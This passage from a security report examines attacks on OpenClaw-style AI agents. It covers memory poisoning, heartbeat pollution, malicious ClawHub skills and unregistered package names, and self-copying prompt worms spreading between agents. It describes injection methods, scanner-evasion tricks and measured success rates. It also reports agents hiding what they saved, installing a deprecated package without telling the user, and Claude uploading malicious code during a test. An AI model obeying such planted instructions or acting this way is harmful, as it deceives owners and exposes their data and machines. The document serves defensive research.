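| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 94% | 60% |
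| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 95% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 95% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 95% | 80% |

Models differed most at the storage stage. Sonnet 4.6 often openly refused to save a memory meant to change its actions, but it acted on such memories more than half the time once they were in place. Memories meant to promote a product or sabotage the user's work were among the easiest to plant, while those meant to leak data were harder.

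The paper's headline figure, that poisoned memories led to the attacker's intended action in 60–89% of cases, is the last column of the table. It leaves out every attack that failed earlier. For the whole chain on related requests, the success rate was between 41.0% and 73.9% for conversation, depending on the model, and between 3.0% and 66.0% for actions. On unrelated requests it never exceeded 5%, because the system rarely loaded the planted memory and the model usually ignored it even when it was loaded. (Multiplying GPT-5.4's three rates for actions gives 79%, which is above the highest rate measured for the whole chain, so the steps are apparently not independent.)

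The software around the model also affects whether planted memories get stored. GPT-5.5's storage rate for memories about actions fell from 91.5% to 46.5% when a separate memory manager decided what to store. GPT-5.5 also stored fewer planted memories in a set-up modelled on Claude's or Gemini's. Sonnet 4.6 still resisted most memories about actions in more permissive set-ups, which suggests that its resistance comes at least partly from training.

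The researchers also tried some attacks on the companies' own websites, and 24 out of 25 worked on both ChatGPT and Claude. They chose these from attacks that had already succeeded, so the result confirms that the real products are vulnerable but can't be used to estimate how often attacks succeed.

*When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), by the same group that studied the heartbeat, reports a second experiment, which tested the whole chain. The researchers put one hostile email among ordinary ones on a working mail server and had the agent process the inbox. An attack counted as successful only if the agent stored the false memory, did not reveal this in its reply, and acted on the memory in a later session. The attack succeeded in 49 of 56 cases (87.5%) on OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, and in 40 of 56 (71.4%) on an agent built with Anthropic's Claude Code software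 and Sonnet 4.6.

These rates are high partly because of how the group chose its cases. It wrote each of 200 false memories directly into the memory of an OpenClaw agent running GPT-5.4, and kept only the 108 that changed the agent's behaviour. If the discarded cases had been included and had all failed, the 87.5% would have been about 47%, which is still serious given that the attacker sends one email and gets no feedback.

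Sonnet 4.6 resisted most of the action-related memories in Pulipaka's test but did badly in the email test. The tests had different goals and agent software, but the main reason for the gap is probably the attacker. Pulipaka and colleagues used one reusable text for all their documents, whereas the email group trained a model to write a new email for each false memory. As with ordinary injection, a model that resists one attacker may not resist a better one. All these models now have successors, some of which resist injection better, so current success rates may be lower.

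How much the agent already remembers should also affect the result. In Pulipaka's later sessions, the planted memory was stored among harmless ones. In the storage tests, existing memories were optional. None of these experiments followed an assistant through months of ordinary use. A database with a year of notes would contain more entries that could be loaded instead of the false one, and some might contradict it. A long MEMORY.md would give less protection, because OpenClaw would still load the poisoned line with the rest.

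The experiments all demonstrate exploits, and the closest example to an observed attack is commercial. Pulipaka and colleagues cite a 2026 report by Microsoft's Defender researchers on recommendations planted in assistants' memories, which would make the assistants favour a company's products in later conversations.

### Pollution through the heartbeat

Because the heartbeat shares the owner's session by default, whatever it reads joins the text that the model uses to answer the owner. The chat window does not show the heartbeat's prompt or its tool calls. When an owner asks an agent to look something up, the agent often gives a source that the owner can check, but it may later repeat a claim it read during a heartbeat as fact, without a source.

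To measure this, Zhang and colleagues built an isolated copy of Moltbook and filled it with false claims that contained no instructions. Some posts recommended software versions with known security holes, others praised badly designed financial products, and others cited academic papers that did not exist. Five OpenClaw agents with different personas, all running on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, read the posts during heartbeats and then did some unrelated tasks. The user then asked them, more or less explicitly, to save their notes. In a new session, the user asked a question related to the false claim.

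Each row of the table covers 45 runs, or nine cases for each of the five agents. The rates are for agents without web search.

| What the user asked | Stored, after reading one post | Misled later | Stored, false post among 20 | Misled later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| To jot down anything interesting | 26.7% | 17.8% | 8.9% | 4.4% |
| To save what it had learned | 40.0% | 24.4% | 17.8% | 11.1% |
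| To save everything important | 64.4% | 42.2% | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| To review the session and update MEMORY.md | 91.1% | 75.6% | 28.9% | 17.8% |

The 91% and 76% rates in the paper's abstract come from the last row, where the user's request was most explicit. The last two columns are closer to real use, because an agent that visits a forum reads many posts. In the first row, where the user did not ask the agent to save anything, it never stored a false claim. In this test, the heartbeat therefore polluted long-term memory only when the owner unwittingly helped by asking the agent to save something. Owners could easily do this, since it is sensible to ask an assistant to save its notes.

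Web search reduced the highest rate of misled answers from 75.6% to 42.2%. It helped most with the financial products and least with the software versions, even though public security advisories listed that software's vulnerabilities.

In a separate test, the user asked the question immediately after the heartbeat. Agreement in the comments made a false post more convincing than a moderator's name did, and anyone with several accounts can produce such agreement. The agent with a sceptical persona was misled in 16.7% of these runs, and the bold one in 61.1%. An owner can therefore get some protection by making the persona in SOUL.md more sceptical, although a suspicious assistant may be less pleasant to use.

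The tests used the OpenClaw version of 24 January 2026. In February, the project received a proposal to remove heartbeats from the session's record if they produced nothing to report. This would shorten the time a false claim stays in the session. It would not help if the agent had already saved the claim, or if the heartbeat had produced something to report.

### Instructions lost when a conversation gets long

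A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. As a session approaches the limit, OpenClaw replaces the older turns with a summary, a step called compaction. It also trims old tool results from the text it sends to the model.

Suppose an owner tells the agent not to delete any email without asking, then gives it a large inbox to sort. The instruction is one line near the start of a conversation that soon contains hundreds of emails. If the agent's summary of the conversation leaves that line out, the agent keeps sorting without the rule, and the owner gets no warning. This can cause harm even without an attacker. Deng and colleagues list the loss of safety instructions through compression among the threats to OpenClaw, but they give no measurements, so it is unclear how often this happens.

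An owner can reduce the risk by writing lasting rules into AGENTS.md, which OpenClaw places in the system prompt rather than the conversation. A poisoned line in MEMORY.md has the same protection, so an attacker's saved rule can outlast a rule that the owner gave only in chat. Trimming can make this worse, because it may remove the hostile page from the session while the summary keeps what the model concluded from it. The model can then no longer check that conclusion against its source.

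Deng and colleagues suggest keeping an untouched copy of the original instructions, periodically comparing the current text with it, and reloading the instructions if the two differ too much. They did not test this. The comparison might miss the loss of one short sentence, since the rest of the text would still be about the same task.

### Controlling what goes into memory

The most direct defence is to check each entry before the agent saves it. Deng and colleagues propose a filter that rejects entries meant to set rules. It should catch the C++ example, which is plainly an order rather than a fact about the user. It would be less reliable for a note that the owner's accountant has a new email address, because an assistant should remember that kind of information and the wording doesn't show whether it is true.

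Pulipaka and colleagues tested whether warnings in the system prompt would stop models from saving planted memories. A simple warning barely helped GPT-5.4, which still stored 96.8% of the memories about conversation. A warning refined by an automatic optimiser reduced this to zero, or to 2.6% when the attacker could adapt to it. On Kimi K2.6, the same warning reduced storage from 95.0% to 6.2%, but an adaptive attacker raised it to 64.6%. Combining the simple warning with marking all outside text as untrusted kept Kimi below 4% even against the adaptive attacker, but DeepSeek V4 Pro still stored more than half. Owners therefore can't assume that a warning that works on one model will work on another. Neither type of warning stopped the models from saving what users directly asked them to remember.

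Detectors also had some success in the study. One type reads the model's internal activity and could distinguish poisoned documents from clean ones after training on only 125 examples. Customers of OpenAI or Anthropic can't see that activity, so only the developer could use such a detector on those models.

Asking the owner to approve each entry works where a filter can't, because the owner knows whether the accountant has moved. The request should come from the gateway and show the exact text, since the email attack succeeded only when the agent's reply didn't mention what it had saved. But an assistant that learns many small things a day will produce many requests, and most owners will soon approve them without reading. Entries from overnight heartbeats would also have to wait until morning.

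A record of each entry's source, or provenance, would let the owner or the software treat a note from a stranger's email differently from one the owner dictated. The gateway has to keep this record, because a model that has been fooled may name the wrong source. Even then, a single note often combines the owner's words with something from a web page, and later summaries mix the sources further. The record is also useless unless something acts on it, for example by barring notes from email from any decision about payments. (Similar labels can follow data during a single task, which is a separate defence.)

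Provenance also lets an agent keep untrusted notes in a separate store. *ZoneClaw* (2026) proposes dividing the memory of OpenClaw-style agents into zones, and Zhang and colleagues suggest running the heartbeat in a session of its own. Separation would keep a forum post out of the system prompt in later sessions. But the owner will sometimes ask what the clinic wrote or what people on the forum recommend. The agent then has to load the untrusted notes to answer, and they can influence it again during that session.

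Giving entries an expiry date limits how long a poisoned one can do harm. It does not stop an entry that takes effect the next day, and the agent may renew an old entry by repeating it in a new note. Xu and Chen point out that expiry also deletes the useful context that memory is meant to keep. A note about a user's allergy, for example, should not expire after 30 days. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) finds the same conflict in memory design generally. Saving and loading memories eagerly makes agents better at long tasks but gives attackers more opportunities, which existing defences against prompt injection address only partly.

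### Why removing the hostile page does not clean the agent

Deleting a malicious post from a forum doesn't remove what agents saved after reading it. The stored entry is usually in the model's own words, so searching the agent's files for the post's text may find nothing. The agent may also have repeated the claim in its daily notes, a session summary or a document it wrote for its owner.

Deleting the line from MEMORY.md may not be enough. If the session in which the agent read the post is still open, the claim is still in the conversation, and the agent can save it again the next time somebody asks for notes. So the owner should first stop the heartbeat and end the session, then check every file the agent can edit, including HEARTBEAT.md and the standing instructions.

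Deng and colleagues propose that the system regularly save a checked snapshot of the memory, protect it with hashes and return to an earlier snapshot if something looks wrong. They do not test this proposal. The hashes can show that nobody has altered a snapshot since it was made, but not that its contents were true at the time. To choose the right snapshot, the owner has to know when the poisoning happened, and a planted memory may lie unused for months before a related request brings it up. By then, even the oldest available snapshot may contain it.

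Restoring an earlier copy of the memory also deletes everything the agent has learned since. Because OpenClaw's memory is plain text, the owner can instead compare the old and new files line by line and remove only the suspicious entries. This is practical for a few pages of notes but not for a large database. Neither method recalls emails the agent sent or reverses payments it made while the false memory was in place.

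## Malicious skills and software packages

The agent's owner installs a malicious skill themselves, so the attacker who published it doesn't have to break into anything. Supply-chain attacks of this kind appeared on ClawHub within a week of OpenClaw's surge in popularity.

### Why a skill is riskier than an ordinary package

A skill affects an agent through its written instructions, which the model reads, and through its scripts, which run with the agent's access to the machine. A package from npm or PyPI, the main registries for JavaScript and Python code, usually runs with all the access of the person who installs it. Snyk (2026), a security firm, therefore overstates the difference when it contrasts skills with traditional packages, which it describes as running in isolation.

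A bigger difference between skills and ordinary packages is that skills include written instructions for the agent. An ordinary package can do only what its code does, but a skill for writing weekly reports could include an extra instruction to send each report to a second address. The agent would do this with its normal email tool and the owner's account, so the skill would need no code.

Scanners built for code can easily miss such a sentence because they look for known malware and suspicious commands, and plain English contains neither. *ClawHavoc*, a report by the Chinese antivirus company Antiy, acknowledges that the company's own detection had treated ordinary text as harmless and skipped it.

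Attackers often combine malicious code with prompt injection. *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*, by Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, describes 76 malicious skills that their team at Snyk confirmed by hand. All of them contained malicious code, and 91% also contained a prompt injection. For example, an attacker might use the injection to tell the agent that it is in a developer mode where security warnings are meaningless, then instruct it to run a setup script.

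A skill can also change after review. About 2.9% of the ClawHub skills in the study fetched code or instructions from elsewhere while running, so reviewing their published copies reveals little about what they will do later. Moltbook's skill was one of these. It fetched the instruction file described earlier and replaced its own files whenever the site had a new version.

### How ClawHub accepted skills

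A user needed only one text file, SKILL.md, and a GitHub account at least a week old to publish on ClawHub. Nobody reviewed the skill, and the author did not have to sign it. Snyk found that submissions rose from under 50 a day in mid-January to over 500 a day by early February, so manual review would soon have fallen behind.

After the first attacks, Steinberger added a way to report skills. According to Antiy, ClawHub automatically hides a skill once three users have reported it. Reporting only helps after somebody has noticed the problem, and a person with three accounts could use it to hide a competitor's legitimate skill.

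### The ClawHavoc campaign

Antiy dates the first malicious skill to 27 January, the day bots seized the project's account names. The skill posed as a trading bot for Polymarket, a prediction market. A few more followed over the next two days. On 31 January, seven accounts uploaded 386 malicious skills, 354 of them from one account, hightower6eu.

The next day, Koi Security (2026) published an audit of all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub. Its researcher Oren Yomtov used his own OpenClaw agent for the audit and checked every finding himself. Koi found 341 malicious skills and attributed 335 to one campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. About half posed as tools for cryptocurrency or prediction markets. Others supposedly summarised YouTube videos, tracked share prices or connected the agent to Google's office programs, and 29 imitated the name of ClawHub's command-line tool.

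The skills looked professional, with 500–700 lines of documentation that Antiy suspects an AI wrote. A "Prerequisites" section listed a helper program as required. Windows users got a link to a password-protected archive on GitHub, with the password next to the link. The password prevented virus scanners from inspecting the archive. Mac users got a link to a text-sharing page with a command to paste into the terminal. The readable part of the command displayed an official-looking address, and an encoded part downloaded and ran malware from the attackers' server.

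On Macs, the malware was Atomic Stealer, which its makers rent out on Telegram for $500 to $1,000 a month. It steals saved passwords, browser data, chat logs, login keys and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet. According to Antiy, it also displayed a fake prompt for the computer's password.

In this form of the attack, the owner runs the malware. Sandboxing the agent would not have protected an owner who pasted the command into a terminal outside the sandbox. Antiy argues that technically skilled people were especially vulnerable because they are used to installing extra components for AI tools, whereas a beginner might not find the terminal. Snyk describes other skills with instructions for the agent, rather than the owner, to download the malware.

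Koi Security treats the other six skills as separate from the campaign. Two were working trading tools, but a command about 180 lines into the code gave the attacker control of the machine whenever the owner searched for a market. A weather tool sent the agent's file of API keys to an outside address. The last three asked users to install a fake login program. Its Mac version came from the same server as ClawHavoc's malware, so these three probably belonged to the campaign after all. The Hacker News (2026) reports that OpenSourceMalware, which investigated the malicious skills in parallel, also found that they shared infrastructure.

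Antiy traced all the malicious packages it found to 12 accounts, two of which had uploaded 90% of the packages. It did not establish whether the accounts belonged to one group.

The project announced on 3 February that it had removed the skills by hand, but some remained. Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* reports that ClawHub took down a fake copy of its command-line tool that day, but a variant with a slightly different name stayed up and had almost 100 installations. On 5 February, Antiy could still download 60 packages from one of the 12 accounts. By 16 February, Koi Security's count of malicious skills had reached 824, including some fake security scanners.

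### Uploads, downloads and victims

The number of malicious skills doesn't measure how many people the attackers harmed. The 60 packages that Antiy found still online had 14,285 downloads in total, an average of 238 each, but download counts are also a poor guide to infections. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that publishers can inflate them, and some downloads presumably came from security firms. A person who downloaded a ClawHavoc skill also had to install the "prerequisite" to be infected.

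The original reports from Koi Security, Antiy and Snyk do not identify any victims. An appendix to Antiy's report states that the skills had infected Windows and Mac users by 30 January, but Antiy labels that timeline as AI-generated and gives no evidence for the infections. ClawHavoc counts as an observed attack because criminals offered working malware to real users. With thousands of downloads, someone probably followed the instructions, but nobody has published a reliable number of victims.

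### Why the published counts differ

The next table includes an academic audit, *ClawdPwned*, and a Bitdefender estimate reported by Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks.

| Source | Sample | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi Security, 1 February | All 2,857 skills on ClawHub | Malicious skills | 341 (11.9%) |
| Koi Security, 16 February | Over 10,700 skills | Malicious skills found so far | 824 (at most 7.7%) |
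| Antiy, 5 February | ClawHub's upload history, including removed skills | Malicious packages | 1,184 |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, early February | 3,984 skills | Malicious skills confirmed by hand | 76 (1.9%) |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, early February | The same 3,984 | Skills with at least one critical flaw | 534 (13.4%) |
| Snyk, 5 February | The same 3,984 | Skills with any security flaw | 1,467 (36.8%) |
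| *ClawdPwned* | 2,556 skills | Likely malicious skills | 49 (1.9%) |
| Bitdefender, early February | Skills from the first few weeks | Skills with malicious payloads | About 17% |

Antiy's total is more than three times Koi Security's first count, partly because it covers four more days and includes packages that ClawHub had already deleted. Counting each version of a skill as a separate package could also explain some of the difference, but Antiy does not say whether it did this. Dividing Antiy's 1,184 malicious packages by the 3,498 skills left on ClawHub after the clean-up would not give the percentage of skills that were malicious, because most of the malicious packages had already been removed.

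The figure of 76 is low because Beurer-Kellner and colleagues counted only skills they had confirmed by hand, from an incomplete copy of the registry. They call the number an undercount. Their automatic detector for suspicious downloads flagged 10.9% of ClawHub's skills, which is close to Koi Security's 11.9%, and it checks for the same signs, such as password-protected archives from unknown publishers. Many of the flagged skills may therefore have been ClawHavoc skills that the team did not check by hand.

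Snyk's two largest numbers include careless skills as well as malicious ones. Snyk's *280+ Leaky Skills* (2026), for instance, describes 283 skills that handle passwords or API keys insecurely, a mistake an honest author can easily make. The headline of Snyk's main article gives 1,467 "malicious payloads" and prompt injection in 36% of skills, but according to the article itself, 1,467 skills had some kind of flaw, and the detector found prompt injection in 2.6% of the skills on ClawHub.

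Koi Security's 11.9% is probably the best estimate of how much of the registry was malicious in the first days of February, since it covers every skill available on one day. But it doesn't measure how likely a typical user was to install malware. Two accounts had uploaded most of the malicious packages, many of them near-copies with a few random letters added to the name, so the percentage mainly reflects how fast a script can upload files. People also don't choose skills at random, and Snyk's scan found no critical flaws among the 100 most-used skills on another directory, skills.sh.

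### What ClawHub's scanners missed

In response to the February reports, ClawHub started checking skills with VirusTotal, a service that runs files through many antivirus programs, and with its own scanner, ClawScan. Unit 42 then examined the registry from February to May 2026 and found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked.

Two of the five skills, published on 17 May, posed as assistants for the charting site TradingView. They used the ClawHavoc method almost unchanged. A "prerequisite" sent users to a text-sharing page with an encoded command, which this time fetched new malware from a new server. ClawHub's automatic check passed one skill and gave no verdict on the other. This was the most embarrassing failure of the five, because more than 300 skills had used the same trick three months earlier in a widely reported campaign.

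The third skill evaded scanning because its author put the malicious command at the start of a file and added 22 megabytes of meaningless characters after it. Many scanners skip very large files to save time. Another security firm, JFrog, had described this skill publicly in March, but it was still available in mid-May.

The last two contained no conventional malware. One, money-radar, offered advice on banks, brokers and cryptocurrency exchanges to users in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. Before every answer, it had the agent fetch a list of about 60 products with links that earned the publisher a commission. The publisher could change the list at any time, and the agent's owner would see only what looked like neutral advice. The other, letssendit, got agents to pool cryptocurrency in its operator's wallet. The operator would buy a new token at the lowest price, give some to the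 agents, and then launch it to the public, who might mistake the agents' activity for real demand. Unit 42 does not report how much anyone lost.

After Unit 42 reported the five skills, ClawHub deleted them and banned the accounts. On 1 June it announced that NVIDIA would also help with screening. The five cases show that the scanners failed in different ways. ClawHub could fix the first two failures by adding a rule for the known trick and rejecting oversized files. To catch the financial schemes, a scanner would have to judge whether advice is honest, and commissions would not be a reliable sign of dishonesty because a legitimate comparison site may earn them too. Unit 42 does not say how many malicious skills the scanners caught, so these cases don't show what share they missed.

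Using more scanners doesn't necessarily settle which skills are dangerous, because scanners often disagree. In *ClawHub Security Signals*, Rivera, Appel and Paz compare the results of VirusTotal, a rule-based checker and an NVIDIA tool on 67,453 skills. For any two of these scanners, at most 10.4% of the skills that either one flagged were flagged by both. All three flagged only 0.69% of the skills, or about 465. The scanners may be good at finding different problems, or many of the flags may be false alarms, and the overlap alone doesn't show which. If ClawHub blocked only the skills that all three flagged, it would miss any dangerous skill that only one scanner caught, but blocking every skill that any of them flagged could remove many legitimate ones.

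Snyk reports better results for its own detectors, claiming that the most serious ones catch 90–100% of malicious skills. But its researchers found the 76 malicious skills in the test by running the detectors and checking what they flagged. The test therefore left out any malicious skill that no detector flagged, so it is weak evidence of what the detectors miss.

### Documentation that names packages nobody owns

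Agents also install ordinary software packages, often using names they find on web pages. Many companies now publish llms.txt, a plain-text guide to their site or product for AI agents, often with installation commands. In August 2026, press reports described a study in which the security firm Pandex examined 6,214 domains belonging to defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology firms, and found 8,265 llms.txt files. According to TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code*, 120 files, each on a different site, pointed to packages or domain names that nobody had registered.

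Mondo, a Bosnian news site, reports that these files contained 227 commands to install missing packages or contact unregistered domains. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code* gives 8,565 files and 237 references. Each number differs from the other reports' figure by one digit, so the differences are probably copying errors. The lower file count appears in more reports, but these may all rely on the same Ars Technica article, which Slashdot's *Claude, Codex, and Hermes Installed Unowned Code Inside Corporate Networks* (2026) quotes.

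Such errors can arise when an employee mistypes a name, or when a company renames a product before release or lets an old domain expire. A person who followed the instructions would get an error message. But anybody can register the missing name and put malware there, and the next agent to follow the instructions will install it.

To test this, the researchers registered a handful of the names and uploaded harmless packages that contacted their server when run. Tom's Hardware reports that the first contact came after four minutes. According to Schneier on Security's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (2026), a Fortune 500 company's system responded within an hour, and a few dozen more responses followed from other large companies and startups. The packages also recorded which programs had started the installation, including Claude, OpenAI's Codex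 and Nous Research's Hermes.

The researchers also asked agents to build a project from a company's documentation, without mentioning llms.txt. OpenAI's Luna and Sol models ran the planted package at least 90% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.8 at medium effort ran it 30%. Tom's Hardware attributes the high rates to the greater autonomy of newer models. Opus 4.8 is also fairly new and autonomous, so differences in training may matter more.

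This exploit was a demonstration, but criminals had already used the method at least once. Mondo reports that a file on clerk.com named an unregistered package, and somebody registered the name and used it to distribute malware. Clerk has since corrected the file. Nobody knows whether any machines were infected.

The attack works without prompt injection. Nobody had planted the instructions, and the agent was right to consider the company's documentation trustworthy. A filter for hostile text would find only an ordinary installation command.

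Wrong names can also come from models. Aikido describes a package name that a language model had apparently invented and that spread as people copied skills from one another. A researcher registered it before any criminal did. Sophos recounts that during a misconfigured security test at Anthropic, Claude read a document that named a missing Python package, registered the name on the public registry and uploaded malicious code. Fifteen real systems downloaded it in about an hour.

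Even a real, correctly named package may be unsafe if its developers have abandoned it. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (2026) covers research by Glow Labs on MCP servers, programs that connect agents to outside services. Glow Labs looked only at sessions in which agents had installed or suggested abandoned servers with known security holes, so its research doesn't show how often agents choose abandoned software. In 98% of cases, the server's name apparently came from the model's training data. Nobody had yet found an attack that used these holes.

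### Which defences would have worked

Verifying publishers would have made ClawHavoc harder to carry out, since the attackers needed only week-old GitHub accounts. A limit on uploads from new accounts would have stopped hightower6eu from publishing hundreds of skills in a day. ClawHub could also have reserved names that closely resemble those of its own tools. Stricter identity checks would discourage some hobbyists, though, and a verified publisher can still be dishonest or lose control of an account.

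Code signing would have done less, because a signature shows only that a file came from the holder of a particular key and hasn't been changed since. This protects users if an intruder alters files on the registry, but the ClawHavoc attackers could have signed their skills with their own keys. Signatures would not have fixed the llms.txt errors either, since a valid signature on a faulty file would only have confirmed that the company wrote the wrong name itself. None of the 110 llms.txt files from hosting companies that webhosting.today (2026) examined was signed, and the format's specification includes no way to check where a file came from.

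The owner pins a skill or package by recording the exact version that somebody has checked, preferably with a hash of its contents, and the agent installs only that version. This protects against a harmless program that turns malicious in an update, which Malwarebytes feared would happen with the cloned OpenClaw code. It gives no protection if the first version is already malicious or if the skill fetches new content every time it runs, as money-radar did. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues therefore advise authors to make skills self-contained and leave updates to the marketplace. Pinning also delays security fixes until somebody checks and approves a newer version.

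Scanning is worthwhile despite its failures, since even a simple rule can catch careless attackers. Snyk recommends holding back any skill with a critical finding until a person has reviewed it. At early February's rates (500 submissions a day, 13.4% with a critical finding), that would have meant 67 reviews a day. A company could manage that, but a project run mainly by volunteers would struggle. The registry's maintainers also have to rescan old skills when they learn of a new trick. Koi Security offers a skill called Clawdex that checks other skills against Koi's list of known malicious ones, so it can't recognise an attack nobody has reported yet.

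Declared permissions would work best against skills that do something unrelated to their purpose. A weather skill, for example, would state that it needs to contact one weather service, and OpenClaw would block it from opening the file of API keys or sending data elsewhere. The declaration has no effect unless software outside the model enforces it, which requires some form of isolation. Declared permissions also wouldn't stop an owner from pasting a command into a terminal. And money-radar could truthfully have declared the website it fetched its list from.

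A company can keep a list of approved package names and versions and let agents install only from that list. This would have stopped the agents in the Pandex test, though developers would have to wait whenever they needed a new package. Asking the agent to check a package first is less reliable. In one session that Glow Labs studied, the agent looked up a package, received a notice that it was deprecated, and installed it anyway without telling the user. Nadav Claude Cohen, a researcher at the firm, suggests using hooks, which many coding tools provide, to run a check before each command. A hook can block an installation even after the model has issued the command.

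## How attacks can spread between agents

On a network where agents read one another's posts, a hijacked agent can pass the attack on by itself, much as a computer worm copies itself from machine to machine. A malicious skill on ClawHub, by contrast, took effect only after somebody installed it.

### What a network adds to one hijacked agent

A hostile forum post can reach every agent that opens the page, whereas a hostile email reaches only one inbox. Heartbeats keep bringing agents back to the forum without their owners prompting them. Because agents can post as well as read, a hijacked agent can spread the attack to others before any owner notices. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, studied about 40 days of activity on Moltbook and found that when a post received comments, the first typically arrived within 55 seconds.

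### One file that thousands of agents followed

Moltbook's agents also regularly fetched the same instructions from the site, in a file called heartbeat.md. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared archived copies of Moltbook's instruction files and found that the interval between fetches fell from four hours to 30 minutes on 5 February. They identified six changes to the files in all and examined the agents' behavior before and after each.

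Around 1 March, Moltbook rewrote heartbeat.md to tell agents not to post just because some time had passed. Daily posts fell by 48%. After a change on 8 February that limited new agents, their average number of first-day actions fell from 33 to four. This second result is weaker evidence that agents obeyed instructions, because Moltbook's server may have rejected the extra actions.

Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that agents follow the steps in the checklist and ignore general advice. Their example is upvoting, which Moltbook had long recommended before adding it to the checklist. But the share of comments with an upvote rose only from 4.4% to 4.8% over four days, so the example is not very convincing. The comparisons also lack control groups, and activity on the site was changing for other reasons. Still, the large drop in March suggests that one edit to one file changed behaviour across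 much of the site within days.

An attacker who controlled the site could have added a step to heartbeat.md that told agents to post their configuration, install a skill or copy further instructions into SOUL.md. With a 30-minute interval, almost every running agent would have received the step within that time, without the attack having to spread from agent to agent. Some models would probably have refused a crude order, but they had more reason to trust this file than an ordinary post because their owners had told them to follow it. At most 33,790 agents were active on any one day, so the attack would have reached tens of thousands, not the 1.5 million that Moltbook advertised.

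No published account describes such an attack. A cautious owner could have checked the file, given the agent a local copy, and reviewed each new version, of which there were only a handful in those 40 days.

### When one hostile post becomes many

Without control of the site, an attacker needs the agents to copy the attack. A simple model shows when copying leads to an outbreak:

R = n × c × m

Here *n* is the number of agents that read a hostile post, *c* is the share of them that comply, and *m* is the number of copies each compliant agent posts. R is the average number of new hostile posts that each hostile post produces. The number of posts grows from round to round if R is above 1, and the outbreak dies out if R is below 1.

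If 200 agents read each post, 1% of them comply, and each agent that complies posts one copy, then R is 200 × 0.01 × 1 = 2. One post leads to two more, then four, and the tenth round adds 1,024. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured *n*, *c* or *m* on Moltbook.

| Change | n | c | m | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 1% | 1 | 2 |
| Models resist better | 200 | 0.4% | 1 | 0.8 |
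| Fewer copies get out | 200 | 1% | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Fewer agents see each post | 80 | 1% | 1 | 0.8 |

With R at 0.8, one hostile post leads to an average of 1 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 5 posts, including the first. In this example, an imperfect defence is enough if it brings compliance below 0.5%.

A posting limit reduces *m*, but it has to be very strict to stop an outbreak. If owners take two days on average to notice and clean a hijacked agent, a limit of one post every five days would reduce *m* to 0.4. Moltbook allowed new agents three posts and 20 comments in their first 24 hours. Such a limit stops a single account from flooding the site, but a worm that needs only one copy from each agent can spread without exceeding it.

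How fast an attack spreads depends on how often agents return, which R doesn't measure. Ten rounds would take about 40 hours if agents visited every four hours, but five hours if they visited every 30 minutes. Moltbook's change of 5 February would therefore have made a worm spread up to eight times faster.

The model also assumes that each copy finds new readers, but many agents may read more than one copy, and an agent that already carries the instructions can't become a new victim. Readership is very uneven. On Moltbook, 59.6% of posts received no comments, so most copies might have disappeared unread while a few on the front page reached thousands of agents. To count toward *c*, an agent must both follow the injected instructions and agree to pass them on, so *c* differs from the success rates of ordinary injections measured earlier on single agents.

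### Self-copying prompts in the laboratory

In 2024, researchers demonstrated a worm called Morris II on AI email assistants. The assistants retrieved stored emails when writing new ones, and a hostile email could contain instructions that made an assistant copy it, including those instructions, into an outgoing message. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) points out that this attack never gained lasting control of an assistant and stopped once the assistant no longer retrieved the hostile email.

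The researchers' own worm gains lasting control of an OpenClaw agent by persuading it to add the attacker's instructions to AGENTS.md. The instructions give the agent a task to run at start-up and tell it to pass them on whenever it talks in a shared channel. The team ran several unmodified copies of OpenClaw on one computer, connected them through a simulated chat channel, and tested five models. The infected agent sent the instructions directly, shared a link to a web page containing them, or recommended a malicious skill. A trial counted as a success only if the new agent saved the instructions, ran the task after a restart, and later passed the instructions on in reply to a harmless message.

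The worm succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials, with rates ranging from 40% on Kimi K2.5 to 84% on MiniMax M2.5. A forum post would probably succeed much less often, because the infected agent in these trials could argue for up to eight turns and try three times. On DeepSeek V3.2, the extra tries raised the rate from 54% to 78%. Malicious skills worked best, at 82%, but the researchers had apparently installed them in advance, so the agents never had to decide whether to install them.

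In 90 further runs, the team let the worm pass from agent to agent up to five times. It averaged 4.8 transfers through skills, 4.1 through web pages and 3.0 through direct messages. Agents reworded the direct messages as they passed them on, so a coordinator's order gradually came to read like a colleague's suggestion. A link leads to the same text however many agents share it. But defenders can take down that one page, while direct messages have no such central point.

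Blocking dangerous commands didn't stop the worm. With the terminal restricted, the start-up task failed every time, but agents still saved the instructions in 75% of trials and passed them on in 70%. An owner would have seen no damage while the agent infected others. OpenClaw's sandbox prevented all three steps, because changes to AGENTS.md disappeared with the sandbox when the session ended. The test measured spread only in a new conversation, so a sandboxed agent might still repeat a hostile message in the conversation where it arrived.

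The attack on OpenClaw also worked on Nous Research's Hermes Agent after the team adapted it. Hermes Agent scans skills before installation. Its scanner blocked the original versions every time but passed the adapted ones, which then succeeded in 57% of 60 trials.

In *Mind Viruses* (2026), Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues studied whether agents would spread an idea by persuading one another. They had a language model write candidate messages, kept those that spread best, and revised them over many rounds. In one experiment, six agents worked together on a coding project, and the researchers gave one of them an ideology to promote. Enthusiasm for whales spread among agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5, and they stopped work on their project and started planning software to translate whale calls. Belief in AI supremacy spread among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and a Qwen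 model, but not among those running on Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4.

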